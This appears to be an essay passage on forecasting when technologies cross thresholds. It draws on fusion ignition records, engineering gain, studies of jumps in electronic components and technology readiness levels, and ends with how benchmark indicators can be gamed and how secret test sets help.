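In the 1960s, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would ignite fusion fuel, but it took two million. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recounted this at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) and said Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation. A forecaster who compared each new laser's energy with his estimate would have expected ignition decades too early.

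The gap can therefore close much faster or more slowly than the achievement grows. Suppose the requirement is *G* times what engineers can now do, their achievement doubles every *a* years, and the requirement halves every *r* years. The time left is

$$t = \frac{\log_2 G}{1/a + 1/r}$$

If the gap is 1,000-fold and the achievement doubles every two years, a fixed requirement takes about 20 years to reach. If the requirement also halves every four years, as better methods might allow, it takes about 13. If the requirement doubles every four years instead (*r* = −4), it takes 40.

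The requirement also depends on the threshold. Breakeven compares fusion energy with the energy reaching the plasma or target, but a power plant has to run its lasers or heaters and still have electricity to sell. If it turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and its lasers or heaters have efficiency *η*, the ratio of electricity sold to electricity used by the plant is

$$Q_{\text{eng}} = 0.4\,\eta\,(Q + 1) - 1$$

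where *Q* is the gain. With a laser efficiency of 10 per cent, a plant with a gain of 24 could only power itself. With a gain of 100, it could sell three times as much electricity as it used. Wurzel and Hsu put the gain needed for practical power at about 100 for lasers and 20 for magnetic machines. NIF's best result is about a 24th of the target for lasers.

NIF's own lasers are much less efficient than that. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that the December 2022 shot drew more than 300 to 400 MJ from the grid. The fusion energy was only about 1 per cent of the electricity used. With those lasers, a plant would need a gain above 360 just to power itself. The low efficiency is partly because NIF's purpose is research for the American nuclear weapons programme rather than generating electricity.

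Neither the triple product nor gain measures reliability. A plant with a two-megajoule laser and a gain of 100 would release 200 MJ per shot, so it would need five shots a second to produce 1,000 megawatts of heat. NIF passed breakeven eight times in the 28 months to April 2025. Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) reports increased damage to NIF's optics, and Livermore has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026) reports that the American government approved an upgrade in April 2026. Livermore expects the upgrade to raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and make yields above 30 MJ possible. A 30 MJ yield would be a gain of about 12, but NIF would still be unable to fire five times a second.

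A plant would also have to make its own tritium, which is scarce in nature and has a half-life of 12.3 years, build its walls to survive constant neutron bombardment, and produce electricity cheap enough to sell. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products because they expect the resulting plants to be cheaper or more acceptable to the public. The design with the best physics record may therefore not be the first to reach the market. Anyone forecasting commercial power would also need to track the cost of electricity and how long machines run between failures.

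### Testing an indicator on the past

The triple product looks worse as a predictor of dates. A forecaster in 1984 had a record of 1.2 × 10²⁰ and a doubling time of 1.2 years. Even an ideal plasma needed another 24-fold increase to ignite, or between four and five doublings. On that trend, a tokamak would have ignited by about 1990, but none in the 2025 update had. The indicator correctly measured how far tokamaks still had to go, but predicting the date also required knowing when governments would pay for larger machines.

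Adding indicators does not necessarily help. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used data on 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues to track 204 capabilities, such as memory chip speed. They tried to predict the years in which the best products would improve by more than about 26 per cent.

Their simple model used only four facts about the record so far, including its recent growth and the time since the last big advance. A second model added 20 indicators of the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and then tested them.

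The larger model did worse in 15 of the 19 years. On average, it was 4.2 percentage points less likely to rank a case with an advance above one without. It was also overconfident. Among its predictions of a 20 to 30 per cent chance of an advance, the average was 24 per cent, but advances followed only 10.7 per cent of the time.

M'Hamdi and Jeong note that their data lack prices, sales and information about how customers use the components. Another likely reason is that the models had few examples to learn from, as few as 55 in the earliest tests. With 24 variables and so few cases, a model can easily fit patterns that are only coincidences.

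Neither the simple model nor the larger one did better than giving every case the same 11 per cent chance, the overall frequency of advances. That constant forecast would have had a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.0975, compared with 0.0980 for the simple model and 0.1048 for the larger one. A forecaster could not have known the exact frequency in advance, but should still compare any indicator with a simple average.

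Timing was hard partly because the advances were brief. In a closer study of 29 capabilities, 78 per cent of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. When a three-year period began with a large advance, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the period's improvement on average. Anyone who waited for the record to start rising would therefore usually have missed most of the improvement.

### Readiness levels and the frequency of jumps

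Governments often describe progress with *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used level 8 to judge 81 predictions about military technology in 2020. At level 8, engineers have built the actual system and shown in tests that it works. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9, because a weapon can reach it only through successful missions, and whether it is sent on any depends on politics.

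The levels help a buyer decide whether a system is ready, but they have the weaknesses of a milestone count. They do not show how much work separates one level from the next. T-3 and TFTR were both laboratory experiments, so the scale for a fusion power plant would show little of the 40,000-fold improvement between them. It can also be difficult to judge whether a technology has been achieved. When eight experts assessed a prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 out of 1, and one gave it zero.

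Kott and Perconti found the predictions quite accurate overall, and those about information technology much more accurate than those about physical effects. But they also cite a study in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of shorter-term ones. Part of the difference is due to that study's stricter scoring, which required a 20-year forecast to come true between 14 and 26 years later. Kott and Perconti counted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it arrived, and gave partial credit.

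Forecasters who extrapolate a trend should also allow for sudden jumps. Sevilla and Riedel cite a study in which the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found a robust discontinuity, a clear break from previous progress, in 32 per cent of them. The group estimated the chance of a discontinuity at about 0.1 per cent a year for each trend.

If the chance of a jump is 0.1 per cent a year, a trend would need to last nearly 400 years to have a 32 per cent chance of one. The trends in the study must therefore have been very long or unusually likely to contain a jump. The rate also depends on how a jump is defined. In the study of electronic components, an advance of more than 26 per cent occurred about 11 per cent of the time. A forecaster can use 1 per cent a decade as a starting point for a rare, very large jump, but should expect smaller ones much more often.

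### When nobody has a theory of the threshold

A sceptic could say that this procedure suits fusion because Lawson had a theory of the threshold, whereas nobody can calculate what an AI system needs to replace a scientist.

An incomplete theory can be enough to judge progress toward a threshold. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma holds its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), they could not reliably predict the power required until a Swiss team published a model in 2026. In the meantime, experimenters could raise the power until the plasma changed and record the level at which it did. This only partly answers the sceptic, because the physicists were missing one detail of a threshold they otherwise understood, while in AI the threshold itself is often unclear.

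Without a theory, forecasters can still define a threshold by what a system must do, run controls and test their indicators on past models. But it is much harder to calculate the requirement or tell whether a method will keep working at full size, so their forecasts should be less precise. Suppose an indicator doubles every year and the threshold is between 10 and 1,000 times its current level. The indicator will then reach the threshold in about three to ten years. A theory that narrowed the threshold to between 90 and 110 times the current level would narrow the date to between 6.5 and 6.8 years away. The wider range is imprecise, but it still shows that a safeguard that takes four years to build should be started now.

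### When an indicator becomes a target

Publishing an indicator gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the technology. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a fusion design sometimes overstate its triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time. If a plasma lasts ten seconds but its confinement time is a tenth of a second, this mistake makes the triple product 100 times too high.

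Their rules make this harder. They accept only measured or inferred values, nearly all from peer-reviewed papers, and will not combine the best temperature from one shot with the best density from a different kind of shot. They also publish temperature, density and confinement time separately, so readers can see what produced a high score.

Aiming for an indicator does little harm when the only way to raise it is to improve the technology. It does more harm in AI, where a developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the test. Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping test questions out of the training data. An independent evaluator could also keep a second set of questions secret and publish only the scores. If a model's score on the public test rose from 60 to 90 while its score on equally difficult secret questions rose from 60 to 65, about 25 of the 30 points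 gained on the public test would probably come from preparing for that test.
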